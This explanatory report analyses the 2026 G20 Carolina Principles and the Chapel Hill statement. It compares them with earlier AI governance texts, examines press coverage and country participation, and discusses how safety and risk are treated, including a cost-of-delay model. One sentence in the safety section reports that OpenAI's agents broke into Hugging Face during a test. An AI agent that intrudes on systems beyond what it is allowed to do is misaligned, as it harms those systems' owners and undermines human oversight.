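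Reporters did not yet have the principles on the first day, so they relied on officials' descriptions and executives' advice to understand the agreement. Axios (2026) reported that Elon Musk told ministers by video that new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal", and that industry leaders criticised European regulation in front of the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was an exception and asked governments to set up safety tests.

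The point Kratsios stressed most was that governments should stop treating each emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", and the agreed text reflects it. In the preamble to the Carolina Principles, the G20 ministers wrote that governments "repeatedly confront common policy considerations" and should learn from how older technologies developed. This view may also explain why the principles never mention AI, although the working group's brief did. A text about technology in general suited the American argument that AI needs no special regime.

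### What the Americans asked for

Reuters reported two American requests on the morning the meeting opened, and they concern different things.

In prepared remarks seen by Reuters, Kratsios described the principles as an agreement to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". Governments would apply existing law for most purposes and write new rules only where a technology raised a new problem.

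The other was about institutions. Citing an unnamed White House official, Rozen wrote that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development". The words are Rozen's paraphrase, although *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) later quoted them as the official's own. Rozen did not report that the official expected the Carolina Principles to include this request. American delegates could have made it in meetings, as advice to other governments about their own plans.

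A government could follow either request without the other. It might create an AI regulator to enforce laws it already had, or give an existing agency many new rules for AI.

### What ministers agreed to

Three aims in the Carolina Principles' part on technology adoption relate to these requests. Under the aim closest to Kratsios's remarks, governments would "focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They would also write new rules "to address gaps rather than duplicating existing protections".

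"Focus" is slightly weaker than "reserve", since someone who focuses on one thing may still do a little of another. "Adequately" matters more, because it gives a government whose privacy law covers AI training data, but covers it badly, a reason to legislate under the agreed wording. The summary in the Chapel Hill statement omits the word. Its wording is that new regulation should deal with considerations "that existing frameworks cannot address", which makes the test seem stricter than it is.

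Another aim is for governments to apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate", to use regulators' "domain expertise, enforcement tools, and contextual understanding of risks". Governments would also rely on existing legal frameworks "where possible" and give regulators flexibility to decide what to do "where existing frameworks do not fit neatly".

Neither the Carolina Principles nor the Chapel Hill statement contains a clause against new regulators. The argument for domain expertise favours a medical regulator over a general AI agency for a diagnostic tool. But it applies less well to a general-purpose model used in medicine, banking and software at once, and a government could reasonably conclude that existing regulators don't fully cover such a model. Kratsios's own remark about not standardising regulators also suggests that new ones are allowed. If countries that adopt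 the principles remain free to organise their regulators as they like, a member may create a new one without breaking them.

### What the press reported

Some reports conflated the requests with the text. The Star and TechRepublic both reported a call to avoid new regulatory bodies, TechRepublic in the headline *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. TechRepublic also said the principles favour rules on "demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks".

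The principles contain no such distinction. It closely resembles the advice of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told reporters in Chapel Hill that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone. Some coverage may have presented his advice as something 20 governments had agreed to. MeriTalk was much closer to the text in emphasizing existing sector-specific rules, but it described them as an alternative to "creating new requirements", which the ministers did not rule out.

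| Subject | American request | Agreed text | Press report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulators | Members should not set them up | No clause | A call to avoid them (The Star) |
| New rules | "reserve" them for "novel considerations" | "focus" them on what existing law "cannot adequately address" | Existing rules "rather than creating new requirements" (MeriTalk) |
| Kinds of harm | Not in the reported requests | No distinction between actual and hypothetical harm | Rules for "demonstrated harms" (TechRepublic) |

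The American government did not make this mistake. The US Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026) describes the principles as a call to invest in research, strengthen the path to market and enable "trusted technology adoption". If the administration had won a promise from China and the European Union to create no new AI regulators, it would surely have said so.

### What the wording can reveal about the talks

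No draft of the US proposal seems to be public. The draft may have contained a ban on new regulators that other members removed, but the evidence fits other explanations at least as well.

One reason for doubt is that the White House official's comment appeared as the meeting opened, when Kratsios was already describing the principles as final. An American delegate still pressing the point on 1 September was therefore probably trying to influence other countries' plans, not the text. The official may also have been loosely describing the preference for existing frameworks. Neither possibility rules out a fight over regulators earlier in the year.

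The US government had its own reasons to avoid such a clause. It had not settled how to oversee AI at home, so a firm promise abroad could have embarrassed whichever side won that argument. Curi reports that the administration was still debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. It had also finalised an unpublished framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed to Axios that the government had reviewed his company's Astra model. He said the review was voluntary, but "we of course did it." David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the G20 ministers that he opposed any new regulatory body for AI because "a thicket of laws" already applied.

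Kratsios's phrase about reserving regulation is also weak evidence. It is more likely to be his summary of the agreed aim than a leftover from an earlier, stricter draft, because he used it to present a text he described as finished.

Attributing particular phrases to particular countries requires the same care. The hosts had put "sovereign policy frameworks" in the working group's brief, so the ministers' call to "preserve national sovereignty" need not have come from China, even though China might have demanded something similar. The second half of that sentence, which allows for "engagement in international discussions", is more likely to be a compromise. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, used the meeting to call for a global system of AI governance with broad consensus and for a leading UN role in setting standards. The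 United States wanted neither, but both countries could accept a sentence that merely permits discussion.

It is hard to tell from an omission what a country argued for in negotiations. Before the meeting, a spokesperson told Reuters that the Canadian delegation would ask countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety". The Carolina Principles include public trust but not safety. Canada may have argued for safety in the working group and failed, or raised it only at Chapel Hill, when it was probably too late to change the wording.

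### Did "all 20 countries" agree?

Lutnick's phrase "all 20 countries", quoted by IANS, is accurate only if the European Union and the African Union count as countries. Rubio had excluded South Africa from the G20 for the whole year of the US presidency, not just from the leaders' summit. The Guardian Nigeria's list of participants at the first sherpa meeting includes every other member.

Other counts for Chapel Hill differ from Lutnick's and from each other. The US Department of Commerce (2026) expected "over 20 countries" in its notice to the media, while ABC11 expected 19 in *G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026). The 19 could be the 18 participating countries plus their guest, Poland, or just the G20's usual number of countries. Yicai reported that guest countries attended as well as members, so Poland was probably there, but the ministers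 wrote the principles in the name of the G20, and Poland is not a member. Lutnick probably just meant "the G20", since he had already called the group "the top 20 countries of the world" in an interview with Axios.

No full attendance list for the Chapel Hill meeting seems to be public. According to news reports, the United States, China, Russia, Brazil, Germany, France, Italy and the European Union attended. Virkkunen's presence matters because the European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable models. The African Union joined the talks in December, but neither the American announcement nor the Reuters reports from the meeting mention a delegate from it. If one attended, Africa was represented at Chapel Hill, but the union's agreement would not commit South Africa.

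South Africa was almost certainly absent from Chapel Hill, since the United States, as host, excluded it from meetings before and after. Channel Africa's *G20 Sherpa meeting was a success* reports South Africa's objection that a founding member needs no invitation. The United States did not accredit South African officials, and South Africa's finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, called the year "a holiday from the G20", according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. In October the United States also excluded South Africa from the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta.

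The consensus at Chapel Hill covered only the members the host had admitted, which excluded South Africa. Not all of those members accepted the exclusion. France defended South Africa's right to attend, and China backed its continued participation after the Atlanta meeting, as IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026) reports.

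## What the Carolina Principles say and what is new in them

The Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers agreed on at Chapel Hill, fill four pages, with a preamble followed by 24 aims in three parts. All 24 are for governments, so the fairest comparison is with the five recommendations to governments in Section 2 of the 2019 G20 AI Principles, not with the duties of AI actors in Section 1. About a quarter of the aims repeat those recommendations. Half of the rest expand on them, and half are new.

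### The preamble

The ministers began with Kratsios's argument that governments keep facing the same problems. They listed these as attracting investment, making policy clear and predictable, and building public trust. Governments should therefore learn from "mature technologies".

The ministers did not name any mature technology or lesson in the preamble, so readers can draw different lessons from it. A reader may conclude from the early internet that light regulation lets an industry grow, or from aviation or medicines that strict testing and licensing earned the trust those industries depend on.

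The Carolina Principles are more specific than the 2019 G20 AI Principles about who should act. Section 2 of the 2019 text is for "governments", but in 2026 the ministers wrote that "all levels of government" would have to adopt policies that promote innovation. That includes states, provinces and cities, which often decide practical matters such as whether delivery robots may use the pavement. National ministers usually can't make promises for their local authorities, so this is more an appeal than a commitment.

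The ministers also asked members to develop their own policies, preserve their sovereignty and apply the principles flexibly in view of "unique national circumstances". A government could therefore pursue some aims and ignore others without contradicting the text. Section 2 contains "as appropriate" in several places but has no such general clause. Michael Kratsios presented the flexibility as a strength. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments can apply the principles "to any novel development and within any legal system". He is probably right, but this also means the principles can't require much change to any country's legal system.

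The principles do not name AI. They apply to emerging technologies in general, and the ministers did not define "emerging". The companion texts make clear that AI is included by referring to "AI and other emerging technologies". Reporters mostly treated the principles as an agreement on AI. A Reuters story in GDN Online, for example, describes what countries would agree to do "when writing rules for AI". This is a fair account of the hosts' purpose, but the wording also has to suit quantum computers and new materials, so it leaves no natural place for problems specific to AI, such as whether people know they are dealing with a machine.

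### Research and development

The seven aims in Part I concern how governments pay for research and how the results reach the market. Governments would invest in foundational research (aim I.1), support shared infrastructure for research and data (I.3), simplify grant applications and reporting (I.4) and consult companies and universities about priorities (I.5).

They would also encourage "blended financing" (I.2), which combines public money with private and venture capital. A government might pay for early work that no investor would fund, then lend alongside private backers once a prototype exists. The public share lowers the investors' risk, so they invest money they would otherwise have withheld. The ministers wanted this across all "technology readiness levels", a scale that runs from a basic idea to equipment proven in use. A common worry about blended finance is that taxpayers absorb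 the losses while investors keep most of the gains. The ministers hoped for "prosperity and opportunity for all our peoples" but did not suggest how to divide the returns.

Under aim I.6, governments would build "lab-to-market pipelines" that link researchers with small businesses, larger companies and investors.

Aim I.7, the most unusual in Part I, is for governments to preserve and share intermediate results from abandoned projects. Researchers seldom publish work that failed, so others may spend years repeating it. The ministers wanted individuals and companies to have access too, within the limits of privacy, security and intellectual property law. Companies have good reason to keep their failures secret, so the aim will probably work best for government-funded research.

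Like recommendation 2.1 in the 2019 G20 annex, the core of Part I favours public and private investment in research, but its purpose is narrower. The 2019 recommendation included research on the "social, legal and ethical implications" of AI, and datasets that are open, representative and respectful of privacy. Part I includes neither, and four of its seven aims mention commercial uses or breakthroughs. It includes even foundational research "with the aim of attracting private sector investment". A government that followed Part I would still fund basic science, but would find little encouragement to fund research on, for example, how hiring software treats older applicants.

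### Testing, and the state as first customer

Part II covers the difficult period between a working prototype and a product that people buy. Four of its eight aims concern supervised or real-world trials.

Aim II.1 provides for regulatory sandboxes, which the 2019 annex had already recommended in different words, and adds "experimental exemptions from select regulatory provisions". Some sandboxes offer a company only supervision and advice, but under an exemption the authority also suspends a particular rule during the trial. For instance, the maker of a driverless delivery van might test it on public roads without the steering wheel that vehicle rules require.

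The ministers set no time limit on exemptions, but they restricted them to "select" provisions and "supervised environments" and wanted "appropriate risk management" to continue. These restrictions matter because sandboxes can be used to make much wider changes. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* criticises a US bill as "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Aim II.1 would only partly support a government that wanted deregulation this broad.

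The European Union was already interested in sandboxes. On 9 September 2026, a week after the Chapel Hill meeting, the European Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on common principles for them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The Commission almost certainly started work on it before the meeting, so European officials probably had little difficulty accepting this part of the American text.

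Aim II.3 covers places for testing, including sandboxes, technical facilities and data infrastructure. Governments would support them where developers lack other ways "to assess feasibility or performance". The tests are mainly meant to find out whether a product works, and the ministers did not propose any joint approval by governments and industry. The Star described this aim loosely when it reported that the principles urge the two to collaborate more closely in vetting new technology.

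Under aim II.4, governments would use data from these trials when they write or revise regulations. This use of trial data is probably the most useful addition in Part II. In 2019 the G20 recommended experiments in one sentence and a review of existing rules in another, without connecting them. Using trial data could lead to stricter rules as well as looser ones. If trials showed that driverless vans often lose their way in snow, a regulator would have good evidence for keeping them off snowy roads.

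The ministers also wanted simpler approval for pilot projects (II.5), arguing that "supervised environments carry lower risk", but they asked governments only to consider a faster review. Their argument is easier to accept for a closed test track than for a trial on a busy street.

Governments would pay for some of this work through "results-based funding" (II.2), which rewards researchers for reaching a target, whereas an ordinary grant pays for their effort whether or not they succeed. A government might offer a prize to the first team that meets a published goal, or make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (Kratsios, 2025) recommended both methods more than a year before the Chapel Hill meeting.

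The method appeals because taxpayers don't pay for failure. But developers have to find their own funding until they succeed, which favours large companies, and the method needs a target that judges can measure. The ministers reserved the method for cases where conventional funding gives too little incentive.

Aim II.7 gives public procurement, or government purchasing, a similar purpose. A new product often struggles to find customers because it has no record of working, which it can't build until someone uses it. If a public hospital buys it first, the company gets income and evidence to show other buyers. But officials may spend public money on products that aren't ready or favour a company they know. The ministers therefore asked for "transparent, competitive" purchasing, though they also wanted it to be "innovation-friendly". Section 2 of the 2019 text does not mention procurement.

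The other two aims are more modest. Governments would write guidelines for early users of a technology that still needs testing in practice (II.6) and provide services that connect researchers with companies (II.8).

### Existing rules first

The first five aims in Part III contain most of the advice on regulation and form a rough sequence. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to deliver medicines by drone.

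Under aim III.1, the government would start with the aviation authority's existing rules. The authority knows the dangers of crowded airspace and already has inspectors and penalties, so it can act sooner than a new body. A US official told Fox News in December 2025 that the White House wanted its allies to adopt "smart, sector-specific regulations tailored to each nation's priorities". The OECD had expressed the general idea earlier, in the preamble to its Recommendation on AI. It noted that laws on privacy, consumer protection, competition and other subjects already apply to AI in part, and that governments might need to reassess some of those laws and develop new approaches. The G20 left this passage out of its 2019 annex, and Section 2 has no equivalent of aim III.1.

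TechRepublic objects that the Chapel Hill consensus puts the burden on agencies "ill-equipped for autonomous systems". The objection is serious, since an expert on aircraft may know very little about the neural network that steers a drone. The ministers recognised that regulators would need flexibility, but none of the 24 aims concerns the regulators' budgets or staff. A government that relied on existing agencies without paying for new expertise could end up with sensible rules that it cannot enforce.

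Aim III.2 applies when the existing rules fall short. For example, if aviation rules assume that a pilot can always see the aircraft, the authority may need a new rule for drones flown beyond the operator's sight. It would not rewrite the rules on noise or maintenance, which already cover drones well enough. A government could still pass a broad law on a technology under this aim, but it would be expected to explain where its existing laws fell short.

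Aim III.3 covers how a company gets approval. If a drone doesn't fit any existing category, the authority could choose a suitable procedure. It would then keep that procedure "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable for those relying on it". "Those relying on it" most naturally refers to companies, although patients waiting for their medicine rely on the procedure too.

Under aim III.4, the authority would focus on results. It might require a drone to avoid obstacles with a certain reliability and let the company choose between cameras and radar. Such standards let companies adopt a better sensor without a change in the law. But someone has to be able to measure the result, which is fairly easy for obstacle avoidance but not for fairness in a lending decision, because people disagree about what a fair outcome would be.

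The ministers' view of who should write standards has also changed. Recommendation 2.5 of the 2019 principles favours global technical standards that are "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven", which gives consumer groups and unions a claim to take part. The Carolina Principles keep a role for international standards bodies, but aim II.3 favours "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led standards". Companies usually know most about what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in standards that their own products already meet.

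Under aim III.5, governments would update their rules if new capabilities or practical experience showed that the rules were "no longer appropriately calibrated to deployed technologies". For example, flight records might show that drones crash far more or far less often than the authority had expected. The equivalent advice in recommendation 2.3 of the 2019 principles leaned towards loosening rules. The 2026 text is more even-handed, because a badly calibrated rule can be too weak as well as too strict. A regulator could also act when the technology's capabilities change, without waiting for an accident.

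Aims III.3 and III.5 are in tension, because a company that has spent heavily to satisfy one procedure will want to keep it, while a regulator with new evidence will want to change it. The ministers suggested no way to resolve this, such as a notice period or a fixed review date. Under aim III.6, governments would take account of the opportunity cost of delay when they evaluate regulatory approaches.

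### Infrastructure, skills and cooperation

The last three aims resemble their 2019 counterparts but leave out much of the detail.

Aim III.7 of the Carolina Principles supports "secure, accessible, trustworthy, and interoperable" infrastructure, much as recommendation 2.2 of the 2019 G20 AI Principles did for AI. The G20 principles also recommended safe, fair, legal and ethical ways of sharing data, such as data trusts. The closest provision in the Carolina Principles is for sharing results from abandoned projects.

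Aim III.8 is to encourage people to use new technology "by building trust" through digital literacy and technical training. Training can help people who avoid a useful tool because they don't understand it, but it does little for those who distrust a tool, perhaps rightly, because it has treated them badly. In recommendation 2.4, the G20 also called for giving people skills, along with a fair transition for workers and support for those who lose their jobs.

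Aim III.9 supports international cooperation and uses the word "voluntary" twice. In 2019 the G20 wanted governments to "actively cooperate", named the OECD as a place to do so and favoured comparable measures of progress. The Carolina Principles name no organisation and propose no such measures. They include "supporting domestic technological capabilities" among the purposes of cooperation, which will appeal to countries that fear depending on American or Chinese technology.

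### Carried over, expanded or new

The table sorts the 24 aims by how closely each follows Section 2. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Aim II.1 counts as an expansion because of its sandboxes, although its exemptions are new.

| Part | Carried over | Expanded | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Research and development | Foundational research (I.1); research infrastructure (I.3) | Blended finance (I.2); lab-to-market links (I.6); results of abandoned projects (I.7) | Simpler grants (I.4); consultation on research priorities (I.5) |
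| II. Testing and commercialisation | None | Sandboxes and exemptions (II.1); test facilities (II.3); use of trial data in rule-making (II.4); guidance for early users (II.6); links between researchers and companies (II.8) | Results-based funding (II.2); faster approval of pilots (II.5); public procurement (II.7) |
| III. Adoption | Review of rules (III.5); infrastructure (III.7); skills (III.8); cooperation (III.9) | Outcome-based standards (III.4) | Existing sector rules first (III.1); new rules for gaps (III.2); clear procedures (III.3); cost of delay (III.6) |

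Most of the expansion comes from recommendation 2.3, on an enabling policy environment, which is only three sentences long. Eleven of the 24 aims now deal with its two subjects, trials and rules. The new aims on regulation are the ones that attracted attention in September 2026. Much of the rest is ordinary innovation policy that many governments would have pursued anyway.

### The six pillars of the Chapel Hill statement

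The Chapel Hill statement is longer than the principles and mostly about AI. In its first pillar, on policy frameworks, the G20 ministers summarised the Carolina Principles and blamed "outdated or inflexible" regulation for unintentionally restricting innovation. The other five pillars deal with subjects the principles cover briefly or not at all.

**Public services.** Pillar 2 is about using AI in government. Ministers aimed to choose promising uses, run pilots and measure the results in a way that suits each use. They would then decide "whether and how" to spend more, which lets a government abandon a pilot that doesn't help anyone. They wrote that they "will pursue practical measures" to buy and deploy AI, a firmer verb than they used anywhere else in the Carolina Principles.

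In Pillar 3 the ministers backed retraining, apprenticeships and AI education for children. They promised to prepare workers for "AI-driven transitions" but, unlike the G20 ministers in 2019, did not call those transitions fair or mention talks with unions.

**Intellectual property.** The 2019 annex does not discuss copyright, which became a major dispute once companies began training AI models on books, pictures and music. In Pillar 4 the ministers recognised that some members require "prior and express consent" from copyright holders while others allow exceptions, and left the matter to "each member's established legal processes". They also wrote of "fair and appropriate remuneration", without deciding who owes it for what. Because the ministers only recorded a disagreement and asked for further study, Howard Lutnick was wrong to say in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement that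 the statement "ensures intellectual property frameworks foster and protect innovation".

**Standards.** Pillar 5 covers standards for AI and the use of AI to compare countries' standards, which could spare exporters from repeating the same tests in each market. Surprisingly, it also has ministers from China, the European Union and the United States together affirming that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Customers can judge whether a model is cheap and useful, but they are much less able to judge whether it leaks data or fails in rare cases. The ministers did write, a sentence earlier, that competition works "alongside standards".

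In Pillar 6, on supply chains, the ministers wanted more diverse suppliers, better information about global production capacity and fewer barriers to foreign companies. This pillar has the least to do with AI policy, although the ministers hoped AI would help companies track shipments and manage risks.

### The AI Prosperity Objectives

On the same day, the G20 (2026) ministers issued nine AI Prosperity Objectives, almost all about training. Governments would "seek to" develop credentials for AI skills, place students with AI companies, support industry-funded doctorates and train teachers. Some training programmes would end with a job. Governments would also share information about how AI is changing occupations.

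These objectives are far more detailed than the 2019 advice on skills, but they cover fewer of the problems that AI may cause for workers. They include plenty of training, but no income support for people who lose their jobs and are looking for work. The last objective promotes "clear communication" about the use of AI in the workplace through partnerships between governments and companies. This would inform workers of their employer's decisions, whereas the social dialogue recommended in 2019 would give them a chance to influence those decisions.

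Companies and universities can support the objectives by signing *The AI Prosperity Compact*, a one-page pledge from the U.S. Department of Commerce. Signatories promise to "put workers at the heart" of the change and to invest voluntarily in training. The pledge sets no spending amount, deadline or number of trainees, so a company could probably keep it by continuing the training it already provides.

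### How the new text relates to the old

The Carolina Principles do not mention the 2019 G20 AI Principles, but two companion texts do. The Chapel Hill statement acknowledges them in Pillar 2, on public services, and the AI Prosperity Objectives acknowledge earlier work on AI, "notably the G20 AI Principles". Neither mention is in a passage on how to regulate AI, and the 2019 principles are missing from Pillar 1 of the Chapel Hill statement, where the G20 ministers summarised their new advice on rules. This may simply be because Pillar 1 covers every emerging technology, while the 2019 text covers only AI.

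The Carolina Principles and the 2019 G20 AI Principles are both non-binding, so there was legally nothing to repeal, and in practice they seldom conflict. The 2019 principles cover AI and begin with what its makers and users should do, while the Carolina Principles cover all emerging technologies and contain only governments' aims. A government could apply its existing banking rules to a lending system, as aim III.1 suggests, and still expect the bank to explain its decisions, as the 2019 principles recommend.

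The Carolina Principles therefore build mostly on the recommendations to governments, the half of the 2019 text that the G20 only noted that year and did not support until 2020. Those recommendations had never attracted much attention. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* listed all five principles for AI actors, then added that guidelines for policymakers were "also included". Giardini and Fritz left the recommendations out of their analysis because they found them "less tangible". The Carolina Principles are much more tangible. Their wording also changes slightly, from "governments should consider" to "we aim to".

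The separation from Section 1, however, leaves the Carolina Principles without an explanation of "trustworthy". Four of the five recommendations in Section 2 concern "trustworthy" AI, and Section 1 explains what that involves. The Carolina Principles use the word to describe deployment, infrastructure and approaches to adoption, but never a technology itself. A government that wanted to know what makes an AI system trustworthy would have to go back to the 2019 text.

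## Safety and risk: what was kept, dropped or turned round

The Carolina Principles do not contain the words "safety" or "harm". By a hand count, they contain "risk" or "risks" four times, "secure" and "trustworthy" three times each, and "reliable" once. "Adoption" appears nine times, including once in a heading.

The number of times a text uses the word "risk" is a poor measure of how well it protects people, though it does show what the writers had in mind. The 2019 G20 annex uses the word only three times, fewer than the Carolina Principles, but all three uses are in the principle on robustness, security and safety, which aims to limit risks. In the 2026 text, the ministers called for risks to be controlled only in the clause saying that risk management should continue inside a regulatory sandbox. They otherwise used the word when discussing regulators' knowledge of their fields, the balance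 between risk and opportunity in standards, and whether supervised trials are low-risk enough to deserve faster approval, which they argued they are.

The absence of the word "safety" can also mislead, because under aim III.1 governments would apply existing sector-specific regulation, and much of the law on aircraft and medicines is about safety. A country that followed the aim would keep those protections for a drone or a diagnostic tool.

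A change in a stock phrase is better evidence than any total. The 2024 UN resolution, the G7 code of conduct and the G20's Rio declaration all refer to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The Chapel Hill statement by G20 ministers uses "secure and trustworthy" six times, never preceded by "safe". G7 leaders had already dropped the word at Kananaskis in 2025. Because it is repeatedly missing from a fixed phrase, somebody probably decided to remove it.

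### Harms, tests, limits and frontier models

| | 2019 G20 AI Principles | G7 code, 2023 | Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024 | Carolina Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Seven kinds, from weapons to chain reactions | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | None |
| Search for danger before release | Risk management in every phase | Tests at several checkpoints | Safety tests by frontier developers | Trials of feasibility and performance |
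| Point at which to stop | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Some systems "not acceptable" | Thresholds that companies set | None |
| Frontier AI as a special case | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The Carolina Principles name no harm that an emerging technology might cause. They come closest in aim I.7, where privacy, security and data protection limit what governments may share from abandoned research. The only loss they mention is the opportunity cost of adopting a technology late or not at all.

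The breadth of the text is a reasonable excuse for not naming specific harms, because a quantum computer that breaks encryption and a new pesticide pose very different dangers. But the ministers could have given regulators something to check by naming harms common to many technologies, such as deliberate misuse or irreversible damage. Ministers in Seoul used wording specific enough to help someone design a test when they wrote that a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons and added "their means of delivery", according to the copy in "The World and Japan" Database (2024).

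Part II of the Carolina Principles covers testing at length, but mainly to find out whether a product works, whereas under the Hiroshima process, developers test for danger. For many products, working well is much the same as being safe, since a delivery van that doesn't brake is neither useful nor safe. But a general-purpose AI model can work well and still be dangerous. A model that finds software flaws quickly would do very well in a performance test, but the same skill is dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and a government could carry out every trial in Part II without discovering that danger.

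Supervision is also a weaker safeguard with AI agents than the ministers assumed in aim II.5, which covers faster approval for pilots. Shortly before the Chapel Hill meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

The Chapel Hill statement's pillar on standards has one phrase that could lead to tests for dangerous abilities, though the G20 ministers did not suggest such tests. They hoped that wider access to AI models would "advance measurement science for AI", meaning better methods of finding out what models can do.

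The older texts set limits of varying strictness, and the companies at Seoul went furthest with their thresholds. The Carolina Principles set no limits. A government could still tighten its rules under aim III.5, or even impose a ban, if the evidence justified it. But none of the 24 aims prompts a government to decide beforehand how much evidence would be enough, and that decision becomes harder once a product has customers.

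On frontier AI, the preamble says only that technologies "may differ in their pace of development and level of maturity". They also differ in how much damage they could do, which is surely more important for policy on frontier models. According to the UK government, governments at Bletchley singled out systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful".

### The Chapel Hill statement on risk and the market

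Ministers said more about risk in the Chapel Hill statement. Its opening paragraph says that policies for innovation "can be supported by" sector-specific, risk-based approaches. The words "can be" and "where appropriate" leave each government free to decide. The statement also limits these approaches to "the deployment of technology". Frontier developers create risks while they train and test a model too, so the G7 code covers the whole life of a system. A regulator whose oversight began at deployment would not have covered the test that ended at Hugging Face.

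In the pillar on policy frameworks, the ministers described the Carolina Principles as a foundation for policies that would maximise benefits "while protecting our peoples from risks". This is the plainest statement of a protective purpose in either document, but it does not appear in the principles themselves, so a government or company that cites only the principles will leave it out.

The ministers' trust in consumers to choose between AI models is a poor safeguard when the person harmed is not the customer. A fraudster may be satisfied with a model because it writes convincing messages, but the people who receive them had no part in choosing it.

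The hope that markets will reward good behaviour predates the Chapel Hill meeting. The OECD said in the preamble to its Recommendation that it wanted to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". But the Recommendation also gave AI actors duties towards everyone their systems affect, including people who are not customers.

### Aim III.6 and the cost of waiting

Under aim III.6, governments would consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when they compare ways of regulating. An opportunity cost is the benefit someone gives up by choosing one course over another. If a regulator holds back a useful medical device for a year, some patients the device would have saved will die. Because nobody can identify these patients, they are easier to overlook than the victims of a faulty device, who are known and can sue. The aim corrects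 this bias, and any competent cost-benefit analysis would also include opportunity costs.

Suppose that an AI system for reading medical scans would save 500 lives a year, and that a regulator can approve it now or test it for a year first. There is a 10 percent chance that the system has a hidden fault, which would cause 2,000 deaths in the year before doctors noticed and corrected it. If the fault exists, a year of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding it.

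- Lives lost by waiting: 500
- Expected lives saved by testing: 0.10 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 100

The regulator should approve the system now. More generally, waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *B*. Here *p* is the chance of the fault, *d* the chance that testing finds it, *H* the harm the fault would do and *B* the benefit lost by waiting. Only *p* and *H* vary in the table.

| Case | Chance of the harm | Lives lost if it happens | Expected lives saved by testing | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
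|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that doctors correct after a year | 10% | 2,000 | 100 | 500 | Approve |
| Same fault, but nobody can correct it for 20 years | 10% | 40,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Wait |
| Rare disaster | 0.1% | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | Wait |
| Even rarer disaster | 0.01% | 2,000,000 | 100 | 500 | Approve |

In the second row, the fault is no more likely and no worse in any one year, so the answer changes only because the harm continues. A hospital can stop the harm from a faulty scanner by switching it off, but a company can't take back a model once strangers have copied its weights.

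Rare disasters are harder to handle. A general-purpose model might have the same benefits and a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe. The regulator should then wait, although 999 times out of 1,000 no catastrophe would have followed and the delay will look like a waste of 500 lives. If the chance is one in 10,000, the regulator should approve the model. The answer changes at one in 2,000, but nobody knows how to measure a probability that small for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Two careful officials could both apply aim III.6 and give opposite advice because their guesses differ.

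This gives measurable effects more weight in the calculation. The pilots and sandboxes in Part II would produce good figures on a technology's benefits and everyday faults, but none on a disaster that happens one time in a thousand. An official who has to defend a decision will tend to rely on those figures.

Expected values may also understate how bad catastrophes are. Two million deaths at once could overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would normally help a society recover, so a regulator might reasonably count them as more than 4,000 times worse than 500 deaths. The deaths of the 500 patients who die while the regulator waits are also irreversible. But the losses from waiting stop growing once the regulator approves the system, while the losses from a harm that nobody can reverse may keep growing.

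The length of the test also matters. In the first case, the delay from a 30-day test would lead to about 41 deaths instead of 500. Even if the test found the hidden fault only a quarter of the time, it would save an expected 50 lives, so the regulator should run this shorter test. Opportunity cost is therefore a good argument for quick tests and a much weaker one for skipping them. The ministers may have meant something like this by "trustworthy, secure, and timely approaches to adoption".

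The main objection to aim III.6 is that there is no matching aim for governments to consider the harm from adopting a technology too early, although "among other factors" leaves room for harm in the calculation. In a letter to Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, praised the recognition that policymakers should weigh more than "potential risks", which it contrasted with "the very real costs of delaying or foregoing innovation" (C4IP (2026)). But those costs are as hypothetical as the risks, because they depend on benefits that the technology has not yet delivered.

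### Should governments wait for actual harm?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the best-known argument for waiting to regulate. The Star reported that he advised regulating actual harm because he saw AI as still "in its formative stages", and that he wanted companies to take responsibility for safety themselves. He called being left behind "the single worst outcome" and compared AI to water, roads and electricity, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*.

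The comparison weakens Huang's argument, because governments don't usually wait for a fire before regulating electrical wiring. He also has an obvious financial interest, since he was urging countries to build data centres and Nvidia sells the chips for them. The Standard noted that the executives at the meeting wanted less regulation of their growing businesses, or to help write it.

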